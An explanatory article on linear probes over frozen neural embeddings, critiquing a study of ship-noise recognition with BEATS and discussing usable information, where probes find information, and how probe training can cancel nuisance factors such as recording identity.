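# Linear probes on frozen neural representations: reading out a target and suppressing nuisance factors

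## Linear probes, nuisance factors and a study of ship noise

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network while leaving the network itself unchanged. A probe has few weights and needs few labelled examples, so it is an easy way to adapt a large general-purpose network to a new recognition task. Researchers also use probes to study what information the vectors contain. If such a simple classifier can recover a property from the vectors, they must contain information about that property in a fairly accessible form. But they also contain a lot of other information. A network's vector for the sound of a passing ship depends on the ship, but also on the hydrophone (an underwater microphone), the weather and the distance, and a probe for ship type may rely on any of these.

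### Terms

An *embedding* is the vector of numbers that a network produces for an input at a chosen layer. A *frozen model* is a trained network whose weights stay fixed while someone studies or reuses its embeddings. Write z for an embedding of d numbers. For a task with K classes, a *linear probe* computes K scores, known as logits:

s = Wz + b

Here W is a table of K × d weights and b is a list of K offsets. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)), and the probe predicts the class with the largest logit. Training adjusts only W and b, so that the right classes get high probabilities on the labelled examples. With embeddings of 768 numbers and four classes, the probe has 3,076 adjustable numbers, compared with perhaps ninety million in the frozen network.

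The *target* is the property to be read out, such as ship type, a diagnosis, or whether a statement is true. A *nuisance factor* is any other property that changes the embedding, such as the recorder, the scanner, the hospital, or the wording of a prompt. It does most harm when it is *confounded* with the target, meaning that the two are associated in the data used. If most tugs passed in summer and most tankers in winter, a probe could predict ship type well by detecting the season. A target is *decodable* when a stated kind of probe predicts it from the embedding above chance on new data.

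Researchers usually cut a long recording into short clips. If they then divide the clips at random, near-duplicates land in both the training and the test data, so the test data is not really new. A *grouped split* avoids this by keeping all samples from one recording, person or site on the same side. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect on DeepShip, a collection of ship recordings. Their network named the ship type correctly in 69–71% of cases when a random split let the same ships appear on both sides, and in 58–59% when each ship stayed on one side. On another collection, which comes in one-second pieces, accuracy fell from 82–89% to 35–42%. Without a record of where each clip came from, nobody can tell whether a split keeps recordings apart. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, scored 0.99 out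 of 1 on a ready-made split of ShipsEar, a smaller ship collection. They could not trace the clips to their source recordings, so they moved to DeepShip, where they could keep recordings apart.

Two scores will recur. *AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *NMI*, or normalized mutual information, measures how well a set of clusters C matches a set of labels Y:

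NMI = 2 I(Y;C) / (H(Y) + H(C))

The entropy H measures how varied the labels or the clusters are, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The result ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

### The ship-noise study

Ship engines, propellers and hulls make low-frequency noise that disturbs marine animals. Hydrophones collect years of recordings of it, far more than people can label by hand. In *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (*Ecological Informatics*, March 2026), Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues asked whether networks trained on other kinds of sound could recognize ship noise in such recordings. The title of the January preprint, *Decodable but not structured*, summarizes the main finding.

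The study compared sixteen frozen models: three for general audio, four for speech, seven for animal sounds (mostly birds) and two for marine life. None had been trained on the ship collections. Most of the detailed analysis concerns BEATS, a 90-million-parameter network trained without human labels on AudioSet, a collection of more than two million ten-second YouTube clips. BEATS turns ten seconds of sound into an embedding of 768 numbers.

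DeepShip holds about 47 hours of sound from the Strait of Georgia near Vancouver. Each recording has a single ship within two kilometres of the hydrophone, and there are four classes: cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker and tug. Hashemi and colleagues count 265 ships, spread very unevenly across the classes, with 133 tankers and only 17 tugs. The hours per class are nearly equal, so each tug was recorded for much longer on average than each tanker. The team trained on recordings up to November 2017 and tested on those from December 2017 onward, as Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues (2025) had done earlier in *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*. Almost 60% of the test samples come from ships that are absent from the training data.

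However, the calendar split does not introduce a new hydrophone. Deployment histories from Hashemi and colleagues and from Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, show that all DeepShip recordings came from the same one, device 2523. It was deployed three times, at depths that differed by only six metres according to *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025). The test recordings all come from the last deployment, whose opening weeks are in the training data. The DeepShip test therefore covers many new ships and a different part of the year, but the equipment hardly changed.

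ShipsEar comes from the Atlantic coast of Spain and has five classes, one of them background noise with no ship. Hummel and colleagues say it contains eight hours of audio, but other accounts say about three. One of these, *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024), counts 90 recordings lasting from fifteen seconds to ten minutes. Hummel and colleagues used 80% of the recordings for training and the remaining 21 for testing. The test set is so small that, if the recordings were equally long, classifying one more correctly would add almost five percentage points of accuracy. The longest recordings affect accuracy much more than that.

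The team also built a baseline without a pretrained network. They computed log-mel spectrograms, which give the loudness of a sound in 128 frequency bands at each moment, averaged each band over time, and trained a logistic regression (the same kind of linear classifier) on the resulting 128 numbers.

They then tested the embeddings in three ways. First, they grouped the embeddings using k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters by distance, and used NMI to measure how well the clusters matched ship type. Second, they used each test clip as a query, ranked all other test clips by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and computed how reliably clips of the same ship type ranked above the others. Third, they applied the linear probe.

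In a plot of the BEATS embeddings for ShipsEar, the background clips fell into three clumps, and the test set contains three background recordings. So the team repeated the clustering and the ranking with the individual recording as the label instead of ship type. The table gives the results, with a dash for any figure the paper does not report.

| | DeepShip, BEATS | DeepShip, log-mel | ShipsEar, BEATS | ShipsEar, log-mel |
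|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters against ship type (NMI) | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Clusters against recording (NMI) | 0.62 | – | 0.66 | – |
| Ranking by ship type (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Ranking by recording (AUROC) | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | – |
| Linear probe for ship type (accuracy) | 65.4% | 56.4% | 74.0% | 48.6% |

Clips that lie close together in the embedding space mostly come from the same recording, and their closeness is only weakly related to ship type. In the ranking test, BEATS groups ship types no better than averaged loudness does. A linear probe on BEATS still scores 9 points higher on DeepShip and 25 points higher on ShipsEar than the same classifier on the baseline features.

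BEATS was the best of the sixteen models on DeepShip, but overall the pretrained models did less well than the abstract suggests. Ten beat the baseline on DeepShip, five of them by less than two and a half points. Pretraining data made a difference. Three networks of the same design reached 50.1% after training on speech, 54.2% after AudioSet and 56.4% after animal sounds, and the last only tied with the baseline. On ShipsEar thirteen models beat the baseline, and the speech model Wav2Vec2.0 came first with 78.0%, though it reached only 56.8% on DeepShip. With 21 test recordings, such changes in ranking are not surprising.

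The two NMI rows are not strictly comparable either. K-means used four or five clusters when the label was ship type, and 237 (DeepShip) or 21 (ShipsEar) when the label was the recording. Plain NMI does not correct for chance agreement, which raises the score more as the number of clusters grows. The finding still holds, because the ranking test does not have this problem and shows just as clear a gap (0.90 against 0.61 on DeepShip).

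Recording identity in the embeddings is hard to interpret, because all clips from one recording share the ship as well as the weather, the sea and the equipment settings. Hummel and colleagues think the large differences between recordings are likely caused by environment, hydrophone type and recording set-up, though hydrophone type cannot be a cause in DeepShip, which used a single device. Individual ships also have signatures that persist across recordings. Cao and colleagues retrained an audio network to tell 50 ships apart using clips from separate voyages at least six hours apart, and it identified the right ship more than half the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Some of the apparent recording identity may therefore be the identity of the ship, which is hardly a nuisance factor in the sense that wind is.

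Cao and colleagues also found poor clusters but a decent linear probe on DeepShip, using a different network that was also trained on AudioSet. They used the same date boundary but kept each ship to one side of it. The clusters matched ship type with an NMI of 0.19, the ranking gave an AUROC of 0.63, and the probe reached 61.75%. On ShipsEar, however, their clusters matched ship type with an NMI of 0.43, about twice the BEATS figure. How poorly clusters match ship type evidently varies with the model and the data.

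### Does the probe suppress the recording?

Hummel and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that a linear probe can "effectively suppress this recording-specific information and isolate ship-type features". In their account, the probe selects features by giving little weight to the dimensions dominated by recording information and relying on a small subset that carries information about ship type. This is possible in principle, since a weighted sum can be the same for two recordings whose embeddings differ. As evidence that it happened here, they offer a label-shuffling experiment, an experiment with deleted features, and a second round of clustering.

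#### Shuffled labels

The team shuffled the ship-type labels across recordings and retrained the BEATS probe. They reasoned that the probe would still score fairly well if the embeddings mainly encoded recording identity or a spurious cue correlated with ship type. Accuracy fell to 22.9% on DeepShip and 44.6% on ShipsEar, and they concluded that the original scores reflected genuine ship-type structure in the embeddings.

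Hummel and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels would have given much the same result if their conclusion had been wrong. Shuffling can expose a probe's reliance on recording identity only when the same recordings occur in both the training and the test data. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) show how it works with people in place of recordings. They took smartphone voice samples from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, at least a hundred from each person, and let every person's samples fall on both sides of the split. They then shuffled the diagnoses person by person, so that all samples from one person shared the same meaningless label. A classifier still reached an AUROC of about 0.95, which it could only have done by recognising the people, and it did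 no better with the true diagnoses. As Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out, recognising people doesn't help under a grouped split, where no person is on both sides. Hummel and colleagues used a grouped split, so every test recording was new, and a probe trained on shuffled labels could be expected to do no better than chance even if the embeddings held little but recording identity.

They also did not need the experiment to rule out that the probe had memorised recordings, because its original scores came from recordings outside its training data.

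A grouped split does not solve the problem of a confounded cue. Suppose, in the tug and tanker example, that 80 of 100 summer recordings are tugs and 80 of 100 winter recordings are tankers, in both the training and test data. A probe that responds only to the season will be right 80% of the time. Shuffling all the labels freely makes each season half tugs and half tankers, so accuracy drops to 50% even though the probe has learned nothing about ships. Free shuffling breaks both the link between label and ship and the link between label and season, so the drop does not show which of them the probe was using.

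*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) proposes permuting labels only within each level of the suspected confounder. In the example, this means shuffling summer labels among summer recordings and winter labels among winter ones. Summer stays 80% tugs, so the season-only probe still scores 80%. The score after this restricted shuffle measures what the confounder alone can deliver, and the difference between it and the real score is what the target adds. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) also uses the gap between the restricted and the free shuffle to estimate how the classifier would have done without the confounding. Both methods need a record of the confounder. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* lists date, position, wind speed, and hydrophone depth and gain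 among ShipsEar's annotations, so such records exist for that dataset. Hummel and colleagues did not try a restricted shuffle.

Free shuffling tests whether a score could be due to luck. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes it as a check on whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. One shuffles the labels many times and uses the spread of scores to see how often chance does as well as the real labels. Hummel and colleagues report one figure per collection and no spread. The DeepShip figure is unremarkable, since a blind guess among four classes of similar size would get about 25%. The 44.6% on ShipsEar is odd, because chance would be 20% with five equal classes and the log-mel baseline scored only 48.6% with the *true* labels. The most likely explanation is some mix of unequal classes and chance variation in a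 test set of 21 recordings, but the paper gives neither the class shares nor repeated shuffles, so the reader cannot check.

#### Deleted features

The team then kept the trained ShipsEar probe, set each of the 768 embedding features to zero, one at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy. Most deletions made no difference, but a few greatly reduced accuracy. They take this as support for the idea that the probe selects a small subset of the embedding.

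Setting one feature at a time to zero is weak evidence of which features a probe relies on. Zeroing feature j subtracts W_kj z_j from the logit of class k, and the probe's answer changes only if another class then has the highest logit. Suppose a hundred features carry the same information about ship type and the probe weights them equally. Deleting any one removes a hundredth of the evidence and almost never changes an answer, though the probe uses all hundred. Embedding features are often redundant in this way, so most deletions may be harmless whether the probe relies on many features or few. A damaging deletion doesn't show that the feature helps distinguish ships, either. If a feature is normally around 5, setting it to zero shifts a given class's logit by about the same amount for every clip, which can greatly reduce accuracy even if the feature never distinguished one ship from another.

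A better test would delete features in groups, or retrain the probe on the supposed small subset and check whether accuracy holds. But even a clear result would not show that the probe avoids features dominated by recording information, which is the main claim. Testing that claim requires first identifying those features, and the experiment does not examine recording information.

#### Clusters of the probe's output

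The most direct evidence comes from running K-means on the probe's logits instead of the BEATS embeddings. The clusters' match with ship type rose from 0.13 to 0.36 on DeepShip and from 0.22 to 0.42 on ShipsEar. Since the logits have four or five dimensions and the embeddings have 768, the team also tested whether reducing the number of dimensions alone would improve the match as much. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and discards the rest, gave only 0.14 and 0.27.

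That control addresses the concern about the number of dimensions, but a simpler one remains. Training pushes the logits apart by ship type. If a probe classifies 65% of new clips correctly, its logits for those clips must group by ship type to some extent, so the higher NMI is largely another measure of the probe's accuracy. Principal component analysis was a weak baseline because it never uses the ship labels.

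To show that the probe suppresses differences between recordings, one would compare how well recordings can be told apart in the embeddings and in the probe's logits. Hummel and colleagues report this for the embeddings (0.62 and 0.66 in the table), but they give no NMI or AUROC for recording identity in the logits, although the computation is the same.

The raw number would need careful interpretation because each recording has one ship type, so logits that held perfect ship-type information and nothing else would still partly match the recordings. With 21 recordings of equal length spread evenly over five classes, that alone would give an NMI of about 0.69, higher than the 0.66 for the full embeddings. A cleaner test would be whether the logits still distinguish recordings within a single ship type, such as one tug recording from another. A classifier can test this directly. *Identifying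 the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a study of children's movements, trained a classifier to identify the individual child, with samples from each child in both the training and test sets, and it was right every time. One could do the same for recordings by training on the first half of each and testing on the second. If the embeddings passed such a test and the logits failed it, it would be fair to use the word "suppress".

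### What the study leaves open

The study gives good evidence that a linear probe on BEATS distinguishes ship types in new recordings better than the same classifier on averaged loudness. BEATS may have learned from YouTube clips to represent the differences between ships in a form that a weighted sum can use. Or the differences may be clear enough in the sound that any large set of features would work, and 768 features would work better than 128. Distinguishing between these explanations requires further comparisons, for instance with the same network before any training.

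"Suppress" could mean at least three things here: removing information about the recording from the embedding, stopping the logits from varying with the recording, or letting them vary but seldom by enough to change the answer. The first did not happen, because the model is frozen and the recording can still be identified from the embedding. Nobody measured whether the second did. The third would be enough for tests on the same hydrophone in the same strait, but might fail on another hydrophone elsewhere. Anyone planning to use the probe in a new harbour needs to know which of these holds, and whether it would be safer to remove the nuisance factor from the embedding first.

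Hummel and colleagues first take the poor distance-based ranking scores to mean that the embeddings do not seem to encode consistent characteristics of the ship's sound, but a few pages later they use a probe to recover ship type from the same embeddings. Either distance is a poor guide to what a model encodes, or "encodes" should mean more than that a trained classifier can extract the information.

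## The view that a linear probe shows what information a model makes available

The BEATS results don't seem contradictory if "encodes" has more than one meaning. Defenders of probing reply that a good probe score on new data shows that information about the target is *available* at that point in the network, meaning that later layers, or an engineer with a few labelled examples, can use it without much further computation. They say their claim was never about distance.

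### Probes at every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate probe on the output of each layer of image classification networks, using the same labels as the networks themselves. They compared the probes to thermometers at many locations.

In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the pixels, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error rose between consecutive blocks only once, by one percentage point. This steady decline was unexpected, because ordinary training pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

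Some of the improvement may come from longer vectors. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer over the whole image. This leaves one number per channel, so the vectors have 256 entries in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so vector length cannot explain all of the improvement.

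Alain and Bengio also used probes for diagnosis. They built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers, with a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that the first half contributed nothing. In a small network for handwritten digits, the untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, which is one reason critics want controls alongside any probe score.

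### Usable information

Mutual information might seem the natural way to measure what a layer contains, but it cannot explain these results. A network computes the embedding Z from the input X alone, so Z cannot hold more information about the label Y than X did:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is the data processing inequality. By this measure, the raw pixels are at least as good as any later layer, which leaves the fall in error from 99% to 31% unexplained. Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem with a photograph of a lion, shown both as a picture and as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but people could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

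Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solved this by measuring information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f turns an embedding into probabilities for the possible labels, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. The definitions are:

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest loss that any f in V can achieve using Z

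H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest loss that any f in V can achieve without any input

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

Usable information is the amount by which the embedding lowers the best achievable loss. It is never negative, because the family V must include predictors that ignore the input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, it equals R² (the share of variance explained) multiplied by the variance of the target.

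Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise. The two numbers determine the label, so the mutual information between the embedding and the label is one bit. A linear probe cannot use this information because the average embedding is (0, 0) for both labels, and the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half. Its loss is one bit with or without the embedding, so the linearly usable information is zero.

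Suppose the next layer appends the product z₁z₂, which is +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". A linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large enough weight on the product, so the linearly usable information is now one bit. The mutual information was already one bit, so the layer added no information about the label. It made the existing information usable by a linear probe, much as decrypting a message makes its contents usable in Xu and colleagues' example.

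Training a linear probe minimises this kind of loss, so the probe's loss on new data estimates H_V. Accuracy is a rougher score because it ignores the probe's confidence. On a balanced two-class task, a probe that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time extracts about 0.53 bits of a possible 1 bit.

### Why defenders prefer a weak probe

A deeper probe would usually extract more information, but its success would reveal less about the model. The last forty-nine layers of ResNet-50 can be seen as a probe on the output of the first layer, and they recover the class as well as the whole network does. With probes that powerful, the class would seem about equally available everywhere, including in the pixels. A linear probe cannot do that much computation, so if it succeeds late in the network and fails on the pixels, the layers in between made the class linearly readable. Alain and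 Bengio also chose linear probes for a practical reason, which is that training one is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one.

Lee and Kondor (2026) give a more formal argument for simple probes in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Two networks can produce identical outputs even if one's last embedding is a rotated or stretched version of the other's, because the output weights can undo the change. Lee and Kondor proved that, under mild conditions, the last embeddings of two such networks are related by z′ = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix. They argue that a family of probes should give the same results for both networks. Linear probes meet this requirement because any weighted sum of z can be rewritten as a weighted sum of z′ plus a constant. Probes restricted to a few individual features fail it because a rotation mixes the features.

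They then proved that, among families built from a finite set of functions with adjustable weights, only polynomials up to some fixed degree pass. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of features, such as z₁z₂ in the example above. The argument therefore supports simple probes in general but gives no particular reason to stop at linear ones. On a task involving agreement between tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes), a simple degree-2 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points.

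For many tasks, a linear probe and a small neural network perform about equally well. *MedProb* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% in one model and from 81.4% to 81.6% in another. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a small neural network detected true medical statements slightly better than a linear probe, by 0.037 AUROC on average. These small differences suggest that the linear probe misses little information, though a small network trained on limited data can miss information too.

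### Why linear probes might work on transformers

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes succeed because of how transformers are built. A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a running vector for each token. The theory assumes that:

- each layer adds its output to this vector;
- attention, which moves information between tokens, passes it through a linear map;
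- another linear map turns the last vector into scores for the next token;
- the same weights apply at every position in the text.

Saurez and colleagues call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in several contexts and one linear readout recovers its value in all of them. They prove that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. The concept of France, for instance, would occupy the same direction whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille. The theorem holds because, if w·h gives the feature's value in every context, two representations h with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

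The theorem proves less than the title suggests, because the definition of "communicable" already requires that a linear readout works. It does not show that truthfulness, for example, is communicable. The informal argument is more interesting. Much of the information moving through a transformer passes through linear maps, so training should favour features that linear maps can pick up. But this argument covers only part of that information. Saurez and colleagues exempt the mechanism that determines which tokens attention draws on. Transformer layers also contain small nonlinear networks, which can compute whether two numbers are the same or different, so a transformer can use information that no linear probe would find.

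As an example, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around after 96), with a small nonlinear network in place of the final linear map. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same embeddings reached about 20%. In some training runs the embeddings happened to form the circular pattern common in such arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too. With an ordinary linear output, the probe would almost certainly have succeeded, because the output map is itself a linear probe for the answer. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers or other properties.

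More persuasive evidence comes from a test that involved no probe training. Saurez and colleagues took the vectors that a model produces for the names of five countries and used them as directions to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This was right 83% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 38% of the time in the much smaller GPT-2 Small, compared with 20% by chance. Both figures are for the best of each model's many attention heads, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

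### Where the information is

People use probes to say where a model holds some information, meaning the layer, the position within a layer, or the direction in the embedding space.

#### Layers

Alain and Bengio's probes improved steadily with depth, but their target was what the network had learned to output. Probes for other targets often perform best at earlier layers. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), probes on the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted a described viewer's direction and orientation increasingly well up to layer 20, then less well in the last eight layers. Nonlinear probes scored higher but showed the same rise and fall.

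Other information becomes available only in the last layers. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained linear probes to name a colour in a caption, then changed that colour and measured how often the probes gave the new one, minus the rate expected by chance. At the end-of-text token, which serves as a summary of the caption, this score was close to zero up to layer 10 and then rose sharply to 0.31 at layer 12, the last layer.

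#### Tokens, patches and pooling

Garg and Shani repeated the test with sixteen spatial relations, for example changing "on" to "beneath". In the last layer, the probe scored 0.07 at the end-of-text token and 0.93 at the relation's own words, out of a maximum of 0.94. A probe given only the caption's word counts scored 0.37. The end-of-text token therefore loses most of the information about the relation that the layer still holds at the relation's words. But the high score at those words may only mean that the embedding of "beneath" still identifies the word. It does not show that CLIP represents *which* object is beneath which. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, a probe on the end-of-text token could tell original captions from swapped ones only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance.

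The same problem arises with images. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) used SigLIP, a frozen image model that divides a picture into 729 patches and produces a vector for each. Each picture contained one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among ten to fifty distracting shapes. A probe had to name the target's colour and shape correctly both in the original picture and in a copy in which they had changed. Random guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

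With the same model, a linear probe scored 2.8% on the average of all patches, 94.1% on a weighted average whose weights came from a learned query vector, and 99.3% on the average of the target's own patches. When the target was alone in the picture, the probe scored 99.8% on the average of all patches.

The reason is dilution. If changing the target affects M of the N patches and shifts them by Δ on average, the overall average shifts by only

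(M/N) Δ

When the target covers nine of 729 patches, the average shifts by about 1.2% as much as those patches do, and every distracting shape shifts it too. On real photographs, where the task was to name the colours of two objects of the same kind, the plain average scored 1.8%, the learned average 16.2% and the correct region 31.5%. The learned average is a more flexible readout than a linear probe on a fixed vector, because its weights depend on the image. It therefore belongs to a larger family V, and anyone reporting such a result should say so.

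*Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025), whose six models include BEATS, likewise argues that a single vector per sound clip can lose a brief or quiet event. A ship's hum usually lasts through a ten-second clip, so this loss probably affects ship-noise recognition less than the detection of a single bird call.

Changing how tokens are pooled does not always help a probe. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, tested models trained on DNA sequences. The tasks included recognising promoters, the regions where a cell starts to copy a gene, and splice sites, the exact points where the cell cuts and rejoins the copy. Across four models, probes on frozen embeddings reached 95–100% of the scores published for fully retrained models on promoters, but only 60–88% on splice sites. Of the several pooling methods tried on the broadest splice task, the best alternative to a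 plain average scored 0.5243 for HyenaDNA, compared with 0.5240 for the average.

In a closer comparison, Datta and colleagues tested DNABERT-2 with and without adapting its weights, keeping the data, pooling and small nonlinear classifier the same. Adapting the weights raised the promoter score only from 94.8 to 97.2, but the splice score from 49.6 to 95.3. The retrained model computes new embeddings from the DNA letters, so this gain does not show that the frozen embeddings already held the missing splice information. Datta and colleagues think a probe designed for individual tokens or short patterns might recover more. In another of their models, an intermediate layer gave 64% accuracy and the last layer about 60%, so some of the information does seem to fade by the last layer.

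#### Directions

A linear probe for a single quantity has one weight vector, so its prediction changes along one direction in the embedding space. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, examined such directions in CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text. They altered the reverberation, loudness or pitch of clips from five collections of noise, speech and music, and trained probes to predict the result from the 512 numbers in CLAP's embedding. The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by the strength of each frequency. The table gives the range of R² across the five collections. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

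| Target | Linear probe | Nonlinear (kernel) probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Loudness | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Spectral centroid, in hertz | below −1 to 0.43 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Spectral centroid, on a logarithmic scale | 0.36 to 0.97 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

Martel and colleagues conclude that reverberation and loudness are close to linear in the embedding, while the centroid in hertz generally lies on a curved surface that a linear probe cannot fit. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful. A linear probe with all its weights set to zero can still predict the average, so the *best* linear probe should not score far below zero on a large test set drawn from the same kind of data. A score below −1 suggests that training did not find the best probe.

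The logarithmic results support the same conclusion. In the white-noise collection, the team spread the filter frequencies evenly between 500 and 5,000 hertz. Over that range, a frequency and its logarithm have a correlation of about 0.96. The team's linear probe predicted the logarithm with an R² of 0.97, so a linear probe should also predict the frequency itself quite well, yet the probe for hertz had an R² below −1. The scale of the target is the likely cause. With the team's settings, each training step changes a weight by roughly a thousandth, which is very slow if the output has to reach thousands of hertz.

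The probes' directions were partly consistent across collections. For loudness, the weight vectors from different collections had cosine similarities of 0.29 to 0.60, compared with about 0.035 for random vectors. For reverberation, most pairs that excluded white noise fell between 0.17 and 0.46, and the two music collections reached 0.86. For pitch, most pairs were close to the random level. These figures may understate the agreement. A probe's weights also have to cancel whatever else varies in its training data, so two probes can have quite different weights even if loudness changes the embedding in the same way in both collections.

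### What a failed probe shows

A probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure. No probe can beat the best one in its family, so apart from sampling error, a probe's loss on new data can understate the usable information but not overstate it. A good score therefore shows that the information is available under the test conditions. It does not show which cue carries the information. If most tugs pass in summer, for example, information about the season counts as usable information about ship type. A good score also does not show that the model uses the information; showing that requires causal tests.

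A probe can score poorly for many reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of methods for studying how models work internally, gives two: the information is absent, or the probe is not expressive enough. The SigLIP results add a third, which is that the information is in the patches but averaging them hides it. A fourth is poor training. Martel and colleagues' linear probe for loudness, trained on about 4,200 clips, was off by 17.6 units on average, while a constant guess would have been off by about 7.5. With 210,000 clips, its R² was 0.89. The larger set also meant many more training steps, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the extra data.

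Researchers can also choose the wrong description of the target. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes at first failed to recover whether a piece was black or white, though nonlinear probes could. Linear probes worked when the target was changed to whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is. This is a "same or different" function, like the label in the example with z₁ and z₂.

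Sometimes a probe fails because the information is gone. In three of the other audio models that Martel and colleagues tested (Wav2Vec2, WavLM-Large and MERT), neither linear nor nonlinear probes could predict loudness better than a constant guess. The failed probes alone would also have fitted several of the other explanations, but these models rescale every sound to a standard volume at or near the start of processing, which makes the absence of loudness information convincing.

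## The view that training the probe is enough to suppress a nuisance

A target can be readable from an embedding even if a nuisance factor changes the embedding much more than the target does. On one view, the nuisance needs no special treatment, because a probe trained on examples from many recorders, scanners or hospitals will learn weights that respond to the target and to little else. Hummel and colleagues credit their ship-noise probe with doing this. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue more generally, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, that when a classifier relies on a nuisance, the problem is usually the weights it puts on the network's features, and that the features themselves are good enough. Retraining those weights takes far less computation than training a new network, so it matters a lot whether they are right.

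### How a probe cancels a nuisance

Linear discriminant analysis, an old classification method, shows the mechanism most clearly because it has a simple formula for its weights. For two classes with mean embeddings μ₊ and μ₋,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature around its class mean and how strongly each pair of features varies together. If the embeddings in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, no classifier can do better than this one. Logistic regression, the usual probe, then learns the same weights if it has enough data.

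Without the factor Σ⁻¹, the weights would point from one class average to the other. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides this difference by the variance along each main direction of variation, so directions in which embeddings of the *same* class vary a lot get little weight. If recordings differ widely within each ship type, Σ includes that variation, and the probe gives little weight to it without needing recording labels.

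Take an embedding with only two features:

x₁ = y + n + e₁

x₂ = n + e₂

The target y is +1 for a tug and −1 for a tanker. The recording effect n has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, and is unrelated to ship type. The terms e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with a variance of 0.1 each. The target accounts for 1 of the total variance of 19.2, or about 5%. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 63% of the time, because the recording effect has a standard deviation of 3, while the target has a magnitude of only 1. A classifier that uses x₂ alone does no better than chance.

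The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and Σ has 9.1 on its diagonal and 9 elsewhere. The formula gives weights proportional to (9.1, −9), or about (1, −0.99), and the probe's score is

x₁ − 0.99x₂ ≈ y + 0.01n + e₁ − 0.99e₂

The recording effect has shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size, and the probe's accuracy has risen from 63% to 98.8%. This improvement comes entirely from a feature that carries no information about ships by itself.

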